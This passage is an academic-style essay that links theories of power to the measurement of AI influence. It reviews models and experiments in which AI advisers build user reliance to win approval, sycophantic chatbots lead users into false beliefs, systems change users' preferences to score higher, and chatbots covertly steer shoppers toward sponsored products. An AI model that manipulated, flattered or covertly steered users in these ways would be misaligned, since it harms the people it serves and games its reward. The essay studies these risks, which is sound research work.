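Political scientists known as pluralists, who held that no single elite dominated American cities, thought the whole approach was unsound. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes at length, argued that every event has an infinity of alternatives. A researcher could list any number of things that Gary's council did not do in the 1950s. Polsby accepted as evidence of power only the outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. But if residents openly pursued those outcomes, he said, the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of finding them. If residents did not pursue them openly, the researcher is choosing outcomes that he thinks should have mattered to them, and will probably find the power he expected.

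Raymond Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) raised another problem, about inference. If a theory of people's interests predicts that they will protest and they do not, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which from their silence. Wolfinger also complained that the data were hard or impossible to get and would not support sensible conclusions about power anyway.

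Wolfinger's best evidence comes from Bachrach and Baratz's research in Baltimore. They counted conservative appointments to city boards as nondecisions, but also liberal majorities on city task forces. They even counted the main business association's warm support for racial integration, arguing that it widened the gap between middle-class and militant Black residents. Wolfinger concluded that under their definition a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins. This seriously undermines the Baltimore study, because if both opposing and supporting integration counted as business keeping challengers down, the researchers could not have found that business wasn't doing so.

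Lukes first replies that something can be real even if it is difficult or impossible to demonstrate. That is true, but it is no reason to believe in a particular case of hidden power. The better replies answer Polsby by his own standards, with ways for someone other than the researcher to identify the nonevents.

One way to study power without open conflict is to look for grievances that people hold but do not pursue in public. This lets residents decide which outcomes matter, as Polsby wanted, and it can find grievances that the New Haven method would have missed because they never became proposals. Bachrach and Baratz recommended this approach, but Wolfinger complained that they hardly followed it, since they had surveyed Baltimore residents and made almost no use of the answers. The valley Gaventa studied is a better example because people there could say what they held against the company.

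The other way to identify a nonevent is to compare similar places. Gary's missing pollution rule stands out from everything else Gary did not do because East Chicago, a similar city next door, had one. Even Wolfinger notes political scientist Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparative analysis could identify nonevents. Comparison also answers part of Wolfinger's problem about inference. If Crenson's theory that people would rather not be poisoned had been wrong, East Chicago should have had no rule either.

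Evidence of this sort can also count against the critics. Wolfinger cites a study which found that by the early 1960s the reputation of New Haven's citizens' commission had suffered somewhat because people saw it as under the mayor's control. This counts against Bachrach and Baratz's suggestion that the mayor was deferring to the commission, though it does not prove that the commission was weak.

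A reputation for power needs checking against outcomes, though. Wolfinger describes research in Seattle that used people's reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favored a proposed law to restrict unions but were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal was defeated. This example only partly undermines Crenson's explanation of Gary, because a company's reputation for power can deter people whether or not the company deserves it.

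### Whose account of a person's interests?

Unvoiced grievances and comparisons both depend on finding someone who wants the missing thing. If power has shaped everyone's wants, there may be no such person. In 1974 Lukes responded to this problem by appealing to real interests. He admitted that this could look like "a paternalist licence for tyranny", because A might overrule B while claiming to serve B's real interests. His safeguard was that B, not A, identifies B's interests, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" and independently of A's power. Democratic participation was his example of such conditions.

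Ted Benton, an early critic, replied that this only moves the problem, because the researcher still has to say what B would choose under conditions that do not hold now and may never hold. It is also unclear how much of A's power has to be removed before B's answers count, or what to do if a third party, C, is influencing B as well. And if B would have needed a completely different upbringing to reach these conditions, the person choosing may no longer be B. Another critic, Colin Hay, objected to the picture of ordinary people as dupes whose true interests an academic can discern from an ivory tower. According to *Lukes and power* (Mäntysalo, 2023), the objectivism of real interests is still one of the three points on which criticism of the theory concentrates.

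Benton seems to be right that the observer always plays some part in the judgment. But taking people entirely at their word can also mislead. Lukes repeats figures that Amartya Sen used from a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine. Women were significantly worse off than men in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. When the question was only about indifferent health, 45.6% of widowers said yes and no widows did. Sen's explanation is that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction with it. The example is persuasive because there was evidence about the women's condition apart from their answers, but no comparable evidence exists for most of what people want from life.

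The political scientist James Scott doubted that the powerful shape what people want nearly as often as such examples suggest. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he drew on evidence about slaves, serfs, untouchables, prisoners and others under harsh control. They showed their masters deference and even affection, but among themselves, in the slave quarters or at secret religious meetings, they mocked their masters and imagined the order of things reversed. Scott called this private talk the "hidden transcript". He argued that the obedience was mostly tactical, so researchers who relied on public records mistook it for consent.

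Scott distinguished a thick version of false consciousness, in which people believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin one, in which they only think it is inevitable. He rejected both for the societies he studied. He noted that slaves and peasants rebelled often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

Lukes accepts Scott's evidence but thinks Scott generalizes too far from it. The evidence comes from settings of open coercion, where people had every reason to pretend. Where there is no evidence of what people thought in private, Scott tends to presume that their obedience is tactical, which is what he needs to show. People can also resent some of their situation while accepting the rest as natural. Scott conceded that Gaventa's book supports both versions of false consciousness, though he thought his own account supplied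 something the book lacked.

Gaventa partly accepts Scott's criticism, which he calls one of the most useful of his book. He agrees that asking why people are quiet risks underestimating the resistance that does occur. Asking how people manage to resist carries the opposite risk of overstating small local victories. In 2016, around 80% of voters in the valley's four counties, once a strongly Democratic union area, backed Donald Trump. The same region had produced two of the most respected rural community organizations in the country. In a later version of the same essay, Gaventa (2019) argues that commentators who looked only at the support for Trump missed this resistance.

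Lukes also conceded by 2005 that there was no one canonical set of real interests that could settle a moral dispute. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and by what method, and that the researcher has to justify both. He now suggested that the real interest of Gary's residents was in making clean air compatible with employment, which would take nationwide pollution controls so that no town lost out. He also redefined false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead, which works, though never completely, through censorship, disinformation or making things seem natural when they could be otherwise. In the preface on Circus Bazaar's website, he describes the third dimension as beyond direct observation and says that compliance "may only appear to be willing".

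The revised view is easier to defend but harder to use for measurement, because two researchers with different purposes could reasonably give different accounts of the same person's real interests. This disagreement is a serious problem for judging whether an influence was bad for people, but less so for finding out whether the influence existed. Crenson's comparison mostly did not rely on the concept of real interests.

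### What this requires of a study of an AI system

A study of an AI assistant needs a comparable group of people who do not use it, just as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. Suppose a researcher suspects that a job-search assistant steers nurses toward temporary agency work. If the researcher compares nurses who chose to use it with nurses who did not, the groups might differ in other ways, as the two cities did in their political parties. Unlike Crenson, though, the researcher can decide at random who gets the assistant.

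Random assignment does not remove Benton's third party. Nurses in the comparison group will use search engines, talk to colleagues and perhaps ask another AI system. If that system also favors agency work, the two groups may end up in the same jobs. The study will then find no difference, even though either system would have been enough to steer the nurses. Lukes argues more generally that when two influences are each sufficient, neither makes a difference to the result, yet he thinks both exercised power in a sense. The researcher should therefore record what the comparison group used, because a finding of no difference applies only to the comparison with those sources.

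The study also has to show how the influence worked. In Gary, this meant piecing together what people had expected a silent company to do. Agenda control is easier to trace for a researcher with access to an AI system, who can save each list, check which jobs it left out, and run the same request again with different instructions. Preference-shaping is harder to trace because it may build up over months. If the researcher thinks repeated talk about pay changed what the nurses wanted, a fair test would be to give some of them a version of the assistant that brings up pay less often.

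Finally, the researcher should say in advance what result would count against the suspicion, which might be a difference of less than three percentage points between the groups in the share of nurses taking agency work. Private interviews can also help, particularly if an employer requires nurses to use the assistant and they are wary of criticizing it, but the researcher has to decide beforehand how to interpret them. Someone who treats complaints as suppressed grievances and silence as successful preference-shaping will find power whatever the nurses say, as Bachrach and Baratz did with the appointments in Baltimore.

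## Mathematical models of an AI adviser

Crenson had to use another city as a stand-in to estimate what Gary would have done without U.S. Steel. In a mathematical model, the same person can face the same decision with and without an AI adviser, so the baseline is exact. But the modeler has to assume how advice affects people, and the results can depend heavily on that assumption.

### An adviser that can only talk

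Some writers on AI safety have proposed restricting a powerful AI system to answering questions, which seems to limit the harm it can do, since people can always ignore its answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, tests this idea with an adviser that can only send messages. Over time, those messages can change how much of a person's behavior follows the advice.

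Call this share ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 she ignores the adviser, and at ε = 1 she does everything it directs. In round t she is in some situation xₜ, the adviser sends a message mₜ, and her next situation follows the mixture

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

Here T₀ gives the probabilities of each next situation if she does what she would have done anyway, and D gives them if she does as the message directs. Her reliance then changes too:

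εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Reliance fades with disuse at a rate δ (delta), and η (eta) is how strongly a particular message builds it. The factor 1 − εₜ is how much further reliance can grow. If reliance doesn't fade and every message has an η of 0.1, it rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message, 0.19 after two, and about 0.65 after ten. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

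Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she can't find the way by herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

Oberman calls the second equation a deliberate caricature. In it, reliance depends on how strongly messages cultivate it, regardless of whether the advice is good. This assumption is reasonable for a worst case, but a real driver would presumably stop listening to an assistant that kept giving her wrong directions.

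### Two definitions of power

The model defines power differently for the two parties. The person's power is her guaranteed value, the best result she can secure whatever the adviser says. If u is the value she puts on each outcome, then

Wᵤ(x, ε) = max over π, min over σ, of Vᵤ(x, ε; π, σ)

where π is her plan, σ is the adviser's plan for what to say, and V is the total value that results, with later rounds counting for less. She picks the plan that does best against the messages that would be worst for her. The calculation holds ε fixed at its current level.

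The adviser's power is how far it can displace her from her unassisted course:

Dev(x, ε) = max over σ of TV(f with the adviser, f without it)

Each f records how much of her time she spends in each situation taking each action, again with later rounds counting for less. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Over a single round, the adviser's power is therefore the largest value of Dahl's M that it could achieve for anything she might do.

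The paper's smallest example has two actions. Suppose a student spends each evening either working through a math problem herself, which is worth 1 to her, or reading a finished solution, which is worth 0. Left alone, she always does the problem. If ε is 0.3 and the assistant always directs her to the solution, she does the problem on 70% of evenings. Her guaranteed value is then 0.7 per evening, and the assistant can displace her behavior by 0.3. In general, her guaranteed value is 1 − ε and the possible displacement is ε.

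Oberman proves that more reliance never raises guaranteed value, whatever the person wants. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Without this condition, compliance could work against the adviser. For example, an assistant that could only recommend reading the solution, but earned approval when the student did the problem, would do better if the student ignored it. A chatbot that can write almost any text easily meets the condition.

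### Why approval makes reliance worth building

In each round the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a message that builds dependence. Its reward is the user's approval. The helpful answer earns q + αε, where q is approval for the content and αε is the extra approval from a user who has stopped second-guessing the adviser. The dependence-building message earns c less because it is slightly less useful, but it increases ε.

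Suppose the adviser starts from zero reliance and nothing fades. A dependence-building message costs c now and adds αη to its approval in every later round. If γ (gamma) is the weight the adviser gives the next round relative to the present one, those later gains are worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. The message pays for itself when this exceeds c, which happens when

γ > c / (αη + c)

This threshold of patience is 0.5 when α = 1 and both c and η are 0.1. If each message builds reliance ten times more slowly (η = 0.01), the threshold rises to about 0.909, and only an adviser that gives substantial weight to the future will cultivate reliance.

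The same sum works for a session with a fixed number of rounds, after which the assistant's memory and the user's reliance reset to zero. Take α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. A dependence-building message in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each round that remains. In a fifteen-round session there are fourteen of these, worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.0973

This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the adviser just answers. Adding a sixteenth round, with no other change to the adviser or its reward, brings the total to about 0.1020, and the adviser's best policy then includes cultivating reliance.

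In a short session, however, the adviser's policy barely changes. Over sixteen rounds, cultivating reliance is worthwhile only in the first message, so reliance peaks at 1%. The result becomes worrying in long relationships. With the same numbers and no reset, the adviser's best policy is to cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time, and then to answer plainly forever. At higher values of γ, the level of reliance at which it stops cultivating approaches 100%.

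Keeping sessions short can therefore be a safeguard, but only if users like dependence-building messages less than plain answers, so that the adviser benefits from them only later. If users like flattery at least as much as plain answers, c is zero or negative, and even a very short session can reward flattery. This preference seems fairly likely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rated flattering responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

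Oberman also considers a cap on reliance that the conversation cannot change. This limits the guaranteed value a person can lose to the cap divided by (1 − γ)². If γ is 0.9 and the cap is 5%, the person could still lose 5 out of a possible 10, because small diversions add up over many rounds. The adviser also still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap, unless the cap is low enough to leave no room for an increase.

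### Reliance that behavior does not reveal

In this model, how much a message builds reliance does not depend on what it recommends. Suppose the assistant tells the student every evening to do the problem herself, in a warm, flattering way that makes her more likely to follow its next suggestion. She was going to do the problem anyway, so no message changes what she does that evening. If each message has an η of 0.1, ε is 0.65 after ten evenings. If the assistant suggests reading the solution on the eleventh, there is a 65% chance that she does.

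A check that measures how far each message by itself moved her behavior would have given zero for all ten. The give-way share would also be zero, because she never wanted anything other than what the assistant recommended. Even Dahl's M is zero if it covers only what she does on the evening of each message. To detect the influence, a researcher would have to compare how she responds to the eleventh message with how she would have responded without the first ten.

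Oberman proves that every message always passes a safety check, but only for a check that allows each message to move behavior by up to the current ε, which no message can exceed by definition. A check with a fixed limit of, say, 10% would have flagged the eleventh message, but it would still have missed the ten earlier messages that made the eleventh so effective.

Now suppose there is no eleventh message, and a benevolent assistant always recommends what the student would have done anyway. She does all her problems every evening and gets a value of 1, as she would have alone. But her guaranteed value is only 1 − ε, or 0.35, because she would follow the assistant 65% of the time if it started recommending the solutions. Her results therefore depend on the assistant remaining benevolent, which fits Lukes's later view of power as a capacity.

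The paper's summary index of disempowerment does not detect this. It adds the value a person has lost because the adviser has already steered her into a worse situation to the guaranteed value she has lost through reliance. It then subtracts a credit for what the adviser actually delivers above the worst case. For the benevolent assistant, the index is 0 + 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. Anyone using the model to measure power should therefore report guaranteed value separately.

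As long as the assistant recommends what the student would do anyway, a student with an ε of 0.65 behaves exactly like one with an ε of 0. A researcher can tell them apart only by having the assistant sometimes recommend something else. A drop in guaranteed value is also not necessarily harmful. Someone who follows a good doctor's instructions without question has a low guaranteed value and may be much healthier as a result.

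### Does the model match the dimensions of power?

Oberman maps the model onto the three dimensions of power. The compliance share ε corresponds to the first dimension, and the decline in guaranteed value corresponds to the second. The model does not cover the third because the person's utility never changes in it.

The first match is good if the first dimension means power as Dahl defined it in 1957. Strictly, ε is an upper bound on M, since M is zero whenever the adviser recommends what the person would have done anyway. But the first dimension is usually about prevailing in open conflict, and the model does not represent whether the person objects. A student who follows the assistant against her better judgment has the same ε as one who follows it out of habit.

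The second match is much weaker, because agenda control narrows a person's options, while the student can still do the problem or read the solution every evening and knows about both. Reliance makes her less likely to carry out the action she intended. This loss of control over her own behavior comes from the same ε as the first dimension. In her case, guaranteed value is 1 minus the compliance share, so the two supposed dimensions are a single quantity.

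The nurse in the job-search example was not following advice when she took the best job on the list. Her ε was therefore 0 and, under the model, she lost no guaranteed value, although the assistant left her 4 worse off by hiding the two best jobs. One could instead treat the list as a message she obeyed, with an ε of 1, but this would count agenda control as compliance.

A defender could reply that a person's options are the results she can secure, and that reliance does take some of these away. At an ε of 0.65, the student can no longer be sure of doing any problem by herself. This is a fair use of the word "option", and it captures a loss that a count of available actions misses. But it is quite different from what Bachrach and Baratz described, where an issue never comes up for decision.

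Another part of the model comes closer to their idea. Oberman gives an example with a good situation and a bad one that nobody can leave. The adviser keeps directing the person toward the bad one, while a cap holds her reliance at 10%. After twenty rounds she has about an 88% chance of being stuck there, and the cap cannot bring her back. Here the adviser has closed off possibilities by moving her where she cannot reach them. If the model has a second dimension of power, this displacement is a better candidate than the falling guarantee. But the model contains no beliefs, so an adviser in it cannot keep her from learning that an option exists.

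### People who reason from the advice

Oberman deliberately leaves out one common response to advice, which is to reject it but still use it as information. A driver whose assistant recommends an odd turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route, different from both the recommended one and the one she would have taken without the advice. In the model, what she does when she doesn't comply is unaffected by the message.

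Leaving this out makes the stated losses larger. A person who reads the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who doesn't, because she can ignore them. It is an open question whether her guaranteed value also falls steadily as ε rises. But any such guarantee assumes she follows the best possible plan, and people who don't know how their adviser selects information may not have that plan.

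Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who updates her beliefs from what she reads exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she says which one she leans toward, and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. She then updates her beliefs, assuming that the chatbot picked the piece at random.

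If the chatbot always makes up evidence to agree with the user, half of the simulated users become at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. If it can report only true facts but picks the one that best supports what the user has just said, such delusions are less common but still occur.

In the model, when the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two true facts supports it 64% of the time, and the chatbot reports a fact that does. A fact picked at random would support it only 40% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, each message makes her more sure on average. An undecided user will learn the truth more often than not, but three misleading facts in a row early on are enough to push her past that threshold.

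This is agenda control over facts. The chatbot never lied to the user and always agreed with her, so the give-way share is zero. The right baseline is a chatbot that picks its facts at random. Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user that the chatbot might be flattering her. She then had to work out how often it did so, as well as which claim was true. The warning reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

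Batista and Griffiths reach a related result with different mathematics. In their model, the chatbot generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user proposes, and the user treats them as independent evidence. Each user grows more confident in the hypothesis she started with, but the probability of each hypothesis, averaged over many users, does not change. A researcher who compared only average beliefs before and after the conversation would therefore find no influence.

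In a test of this, 557 people saw "2-4-6" and had to guess the rule behind such sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Among people whose further examples came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. This supports the idea that the choice of examples matters, though people did not do significantly worse with the version told to confirm their guesses than with the one told to challenge them.

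### When preferences themselves change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply what Oberman's model lacks. In the usual mathematics of AI training, a single reward function scores every outcome. They use a whole family of them, R_θ, one for each state of mind θ (theta) that a person could be in. The AI's action a can change the person's state of mind as well as the outside world s:

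(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(· | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next round, and doing nothing returns him to normal. In his normal state, Bob gives the system +10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it −100 for doing nothing and +100 for showing him conspiracy theories.

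Whether the system should show Bob conspiracy theories depends on which of his preferences are used to score the outcomes. His initial preferences are those he has before the first round, his current preferences are those he has during each round, and his final preferences are those he ends up with, applied to everything that came before. The totals below compare doing nothing in every round with showing him conspiracy theories in every round.

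| Preferences used | Two rounds: nothing | Two rounds: conspiracy theories | Three rounds: nothing | Three rounds: conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Leaving Bob alone always scores higher under his initial preferences, and changing him always scores higher under his final preferences. Under his current preferences, leaving him alone scores higher with two rounds, but changing him scores higher with three because the later enjoyment outweighs the first −100. The result for current preferences is the least reliable, because it adds scores from two different sets of preferences as though they used the same scale. The other two results each use only one set.

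The choice matters in practice because developers already make it when they use ordinary training methods. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to using current preferences, while chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to using final preferences. Either kind of system can score higher by changing the preferences of the people whose clicks or ratings it is trained on.

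Using initial preferences instead also has problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one. Using initial preferences can also give the system a reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

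A second example shows that no formula can settle which preferences should count. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while she's tired and at +100 once she has energy. All the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, so the mathematics must leave out whatever distinguishes the two cases.

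It is much easier to say whether the AI influenced someone at all. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. This is Dahl's comparison applied to preferences, and it gives the same answer for Bob and Diana regardless of whether either change was good. It requires a way to observe preferences and a clear definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a recommender that always has to show something.

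The definition also covers more than preference-shaping. In this model, a state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods for learning what people want cannot easily separate them. The definition can therefore apply even when Bob's values are unchanged and he has only come to believe false things about the world.

Like Oberman, Carroll and colleagues find that a system with a long time horizon can score higher by influencing people. They prove that, given enough time, a system that maximizes current preferences will change someone's preferences if the change permanently allows higher scores. But short horizons encourage a different kind of influence. Clickbait attracts attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. This is another reason to doubt that short sessions are a general remedy.

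### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals one could give such a system and find a flaw in each. The most cautious goal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets this condition, so the system cannot turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it cannot nudge Diana either.

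Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend inaction, and that influence is unavoidable anyway. They would give the system a budget. At each moment they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under some baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ with the baseline])

Both the total over time and the largest single value must stay under a limit. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of an AI teaching assistant. The person must also endorse the result according to the preferences she ends up with. That condition would be worthless on its own, because Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses everything that happened to him.

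This proposal is useful because it measures how much influence a system has, not only whether it has any. But it compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a system made half its users much keener on taking risks and the other half more cautious by the same amount, the average would not change and the distance would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the difference because it compares whole distributions.

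Kanwal and Tran also separate what the AI does from how it presents information and frames options, and they assign the presentation and framing to designers and institutions. This works well for an app with a fixed menu. But a chatbot writes its own lists and summaries, so much of the framing comes from the model's training and no designer has chosen it. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the framework on real or simulated users, and they acknowledge that the baseline and the limits are partly moral choices.

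*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone is still working out what they think while answering questions, their later answers may be a better guide than their earlier ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where the effects of an AI that closely follows people's values also depend on how society is changing and who is connected to whom.

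The difference between Bob and Diana may be how they feel about the change itself. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about which preferences they have and how they come to have them. Diana might want to be someone who exercises and be happy for a program to push her, while Bob would probably be appalled at the idea of a program feeding him conspiracy theories until he liked them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such preferences directly. A researcher could ask both of them, but would have to do so before they started using the system, because an AI that can change what people want could also change how they feel about having been changed.

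## Experiments on who chooses the options and the information

Mathematical models can show that whoever picks the options or facts could steer a person who then chooses freely. Researchers test how often this works by randomly giving people different menus, orderings or summaries and comparing their choices. The difference between the groups is an estimate of Dahl's M.

### Voting agendas and search rankings

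Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) argues that, within some range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. Plott and Levine applied this theory to the club's vote, then ran laboratory experiments and concluded from the results that the club's decision was not an accident.

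For example, suppose three members vote on the size of a fleet. Ann prefers small to medium and medium to large. Ben's order is medium, large, small, and Cal's is large, small, medium. Different majorities therefore prefer small to medium, medium to large, and large to small. If the chair puts small against medium and then the winner against large, large wins. If the chair starts with medium against large and then puts the winner against small, small wins. Whichever size enters last wins, even though all three members vote for the size they prefer every time. The departure share is therefore zero under any agenda, but M is 1 because changing the order changes the result.

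Plott and Levine could not say how far this influence extends. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), describes it as clearly present when committee members can hardly talk to each other. Knowing about the influence may not protect members much. In a later laboratory study, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that chairs arranged the votes in their own favor and that members punished them only weakly, because chairs repaid support more often than other members did.

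One person with a fixed ranking does not have Ann, Ben and Cal's problem, because she will reach her favorite in whatever order she compares the options. Order would have to influence her in another way, perhaps by determining what she reads. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports the first large tests of this with an algorithm, five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Search rankings that favored one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and AcaWiki's summary of the study reports that 99.5% of one group of participants did not detect the manipulation. A ranking contains no request, and a voter who has come to favor a candidate will vote for her willingly, so the departure share and the give-way share would both be zero.

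Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found the effect again in three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, but this was not an independent replication because it was done by the original researchers. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a separate test in which American adults saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The amount of bias helped predict how far their opinions moved, but only when they clicked through to an article, so a biased ranking may have little effect on people who only skim the results. Voters also hear from relatives, television and the other campaign, so the effect on an election could be much smaller than in a single session with one search engine.

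### Steering shoppers in conversation

The largest experiment on shopping with a language model separates the effect of a list's order from the effect of what the assistant writes about the list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people using an unbiased tool should pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

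Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest used a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot had four versions. One listed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. The researchers also instructed the other three to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these had no further conditions, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one was told to hide what it was doing.

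| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
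| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placement alone had little effect. Persuasion raised the share by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. Only 22.3% of people in the plain persuasion group reported noticing any bias.

Much of the persuasion came from selective description. The chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they tended to attach caveats to the others. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot gave more caveats about the other books and described them in less detail. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not control when the models used each tactic, but it suggests that agenda control over facts accounted for much of the effect.

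Salvi and colleagues did not record which book participants would have picked beforehand, so the give-way share cannot be calculated. In something close to a preference check, participants could keep their book or swap it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. They infer that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, which seems too strong when about two thirds of every group preferred the dollar. The safer conclusion is that people whom a chatbot had steered to a book valued it about as much as other participants valued theirs. Chatbot users were also more satisfied with the experience than users of the search page, so neither satisfaction nor the dollar test would have revealed the steering.

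After the researchers explained the promotion, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, even though many of them had made it because of the chatbot.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an assistant. Assistants with hidden incentives moved the ratings toward harmful options, and adding established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. Because participants had rated the options before the conversation, a measure based on stated preferences could have detected some of this shift.

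### Summaries and missing facts

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top of the page or in the middle. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes in the direction they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries stressing harms also lowered support for related policies and people's intention to act by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while those stressing benefits had no significant effect on either. Placing the summary at the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

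A compliance-based measure would have missed this shift, because the summaries gave no instructions and participants had no earlier answer to abandon. The shift appeared in the comparison with people who saw no summary. That comparison measures the effect of adding a one-sided text to a page, which is different from the effect of leaving something out of a balanced text. To test the housing dispute example, in which a summary omits the tenants, researchers would need to compare that summary with an otherwise identical one that includes them.

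People are also poor judges of this sort of influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether 278 people saw Amazon's AI summaries or user reviews first, and whether these were positive or negative. Both shaped opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants preferred the user reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A survey asking customers whether the summary changed their mind would therefore probably understate its effect.

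Noticing a bias may not help much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans divided a city budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and divided it again. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. People who recognized the bias were no less affected. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Because 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, the influence was partly ordinary advice, and comparing each person's two budgets would have detected much of the effect.

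The evidence on omission by current assistants is thin, because the studies that isolate it have mostly used models in place of people. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models included fewer facts when they summarized a legal case for some of the opposing attorneys than when they summarized it for a judge, but it did not test the summaries on readers. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping assistant chose which questions to ask about customers' needs. When it was instructed not to ask about a rival product's main advantage, the simulated customers ended up with worse choices, but a mild commercial incentive had no effect.

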